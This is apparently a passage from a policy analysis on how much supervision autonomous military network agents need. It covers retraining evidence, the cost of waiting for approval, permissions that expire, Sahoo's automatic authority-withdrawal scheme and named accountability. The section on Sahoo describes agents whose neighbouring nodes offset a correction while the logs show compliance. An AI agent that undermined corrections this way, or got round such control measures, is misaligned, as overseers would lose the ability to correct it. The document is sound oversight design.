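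Retraining weakens the third premise. If an agent completes 30 tasks without a failure but its trainers retrain it after each one, every version has completed only one task. One success alone is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. A small update usually leaves most behaviour unchanged, so the earlier tasks still provide some evidence about the current version, but less than 30 trials of the same agent would. Engineers can reduce the uncertainty by giving the old and new versions the same recorded situations and examining every critical decision that differs.

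An enemy can deliberately make the fourth premise false. If it knows that the agent will be supervised less after months without an attack, it can wait, study the agent, and attack once supervision has been reduced. Six months without an attack may show that the agent does no harm in peacetime, but they provide no evidence about how it responds to an attack.

A controller that gets through 30 jamming episodes without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10 per cent. That could be acceptable for rerouting routine traffic, where a mistake causes a delay of a few seconds, but hardly for decisions that could reveal a unit's position.

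### The case for moving faster

The sixth premise gives the strongest reason to reduce supervision, which is that waiting for approval also does harm. According to NSPM-11, earlier "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while rivals went ahead. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reports the Army's view that its adversaries already use AI against the United States. The Army's response is Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that carry out defensive actions automatically, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project.

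Let f be the share of alarms that are false, D the harm from waiting for approval during a real attack, and M the harm from acting on a false alarm. If a supervisor would catch every false alarm, acting without approval is better when:

f < D / (D + M)

Suppose an intruder takes over a machine every two minutes and approval takes ten minutes, so waiting loses five machines. If wrongly isolating a laptop is as harmful as losing 10 machines, the agent should act at once as long as fewer than a third of its alarms are false. For a command server, where a wrongful isolation might be as harmful as losing 200 machines, the limit is about 2.4 per cent.

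This calculation overstates the value of supervision, since real supervisors miss errors. If the supervisor catches only half of the false alarms, the limits rise to 50 per cent for the laptop and 4.8 per cent for the server. Where people approve almost everything out of habit, asking them adds delay but very little protection, and a commander might as well let the agent act under strict restrictions.

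A faster enemy increases D, which is a reason to delegate. But it does not reduce f, so it is not evidence that the agent is reliable. Delegation also creates new targets. An Army official working on Project Griffin warned that vulnerable agents moving around the network would leave the Army more exposed if an enemy attacked them.

The pressure to match an enemy's speed will be greatest during an attack, when nobody has time for review. A commander can prepare by choosing a wider set of permissions for the agent, testing it in exercises, and setting it to expire a few hours after it takes effect. The unit can then move quickly without inventing its rules in an emergency.

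### Permissions that expire

A permission should lapse when the exercise results behind it no longer apply because the unit has met a new jammer, moved to a different kind of terrain or added new radios. It should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing has changed. An agent that loses permission to act unless a person stops it could go back to needing approval before it acts, until someone renews the permission. For decisions made every second, tighter limits on the agent would work better than approvals.

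The annual policy reviews under NSPM-11 are too slow for deciding when an agent may act with less supervision. Army Cyber Command's task force had a plan for a whole team of agents about six months after it was created. Renewing an agent's permissions every 90 days would keep pace more easily, but each renewal has to involve new evidence, such as the latest sample of reviewed actions. Otherwise the person renewing permissions will fall into the habit of approving without checking, just like the person approving actions.

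Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon approved through senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive does not cover network agents, but a unit could use the same test to decide when a change in the agent or the enemy requires a new review.

It is hard to decide which changes are substantial enough to need a full review. Reviewing every update in full would be impractical for agents retrained between tasks. It would take less work to lower every retrained agent by one level for critical decisions, then restore the old level once it passes a fixed set of tests. Changes to the agent's reward, observations or available actions would still need a full review, because each can alter behaviour in ways the tests do not cover.

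### Withdrawing authority automatically

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes software that reduces the authority of military agents as human control weakens. It scores six aspects of control from 0 to 1, including how well the agents respond to corrections, how recently they reported to the operator, and how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions. The lowest score becomes the overall score. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 they need authorisation for each action, and below 0.2 they switch to a predefined safe behaviour. The restrictions operate outside the agents, so the agents cannot plan around them.

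Sahoo's measure of corrections is a simple ratio:

correction impact = actual change in behaviour / intended change

This measure would suit a radio network well. Suppose a supervisor orders some nodes to cut their power by 10 watts in total. Each node confirms its order and carries it out, but neighbouring nodes raise their power by 6 watts to compensate. The network's total falls by only 4 watts, so the ratio of actual to ordered reduction is 0.4. A log of confirmations would show nothing wrong. Sahoo also suggests sending occasional small, harmless corrections to check whether the agents still respond.

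The full scheme is less convincing. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission for eight surveillance drones, each with a budget of 5 points for irreversible actions. The score for the remaining budget is 1 minus the share already spent. Once a drone has spent more than 2 points, this score falls below 0.6 and the budget freezes, so the drone never gets to use most of it. In the example, the overall score also recovers from 0.71 to 0.86, although the score for the remaining budget was 0.71 and could not have risen unless someone added to the budget.

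Separate triggers would be easier to check than a combined score. For a first deployment they might be:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A node fails to confirm a stop command within 5 seconds | The group loses permission for all critical decisions |
| A rule blocks three similar proposals within ten minutes | That kind of action drops one level |
| Reviewers find a harmful action that nobody stopped | That kind of action drops one level until a person has examined the case |
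| The detector reports a new kind of jamming | Permissions return to the levels tested against unknown jammers |

An enemy may try to trigger these events, just as it may try to trigger the fallback, so each response should affect as few actions and nodes as possible. The system can reduce an agent's authority automatically, but a person should restore it after finding the cause. Sahoo's scheme similarly requires a review of any incident scoring below 0.6, to reconstruct what happened and determine who was accountable.

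### A named person for each permission

A governance board can bring together people who understand the agents, the network and the enemy. But if the board grants a permission and the agent does harm, each member can blame the others. Sahoo divides duties among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies, which makes sense for duties as different as writing software and auditing it. But this division does not specify who is accountable for permitting a particular agent to isolate hosts on a particular network.

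The existing American texts do not settle who decides when an agent may act with less supervision. The 2020 principles leave personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, but do not specify which role grants each permission. NSPM-11 holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable at every level, but that clause concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention mistakes such as an agent cutting off a command post.

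Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had one minute to act, and other people had already decided its training, equipment and classification criteria. In a network, the supervisor should answer for how they used the time and information available, and the officer who granted the permission should answer for whether that time and information were enough.

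That officer needs the power to withdraw the permission, regular reports of errors and near misses, and a deputy to cover when off duty. A separate test team should supply the evidence, since an officer under pressure to show faster results has an incentive to interpret it favourably. The permission can fit on one page listing the action and its limits, the agent's exact version, the conditions in which it passed its tests, the expiry date, the events that end the permission, and the officer's name. If the officer is posted elsewhere and nobody takes over, the permission should lapse.
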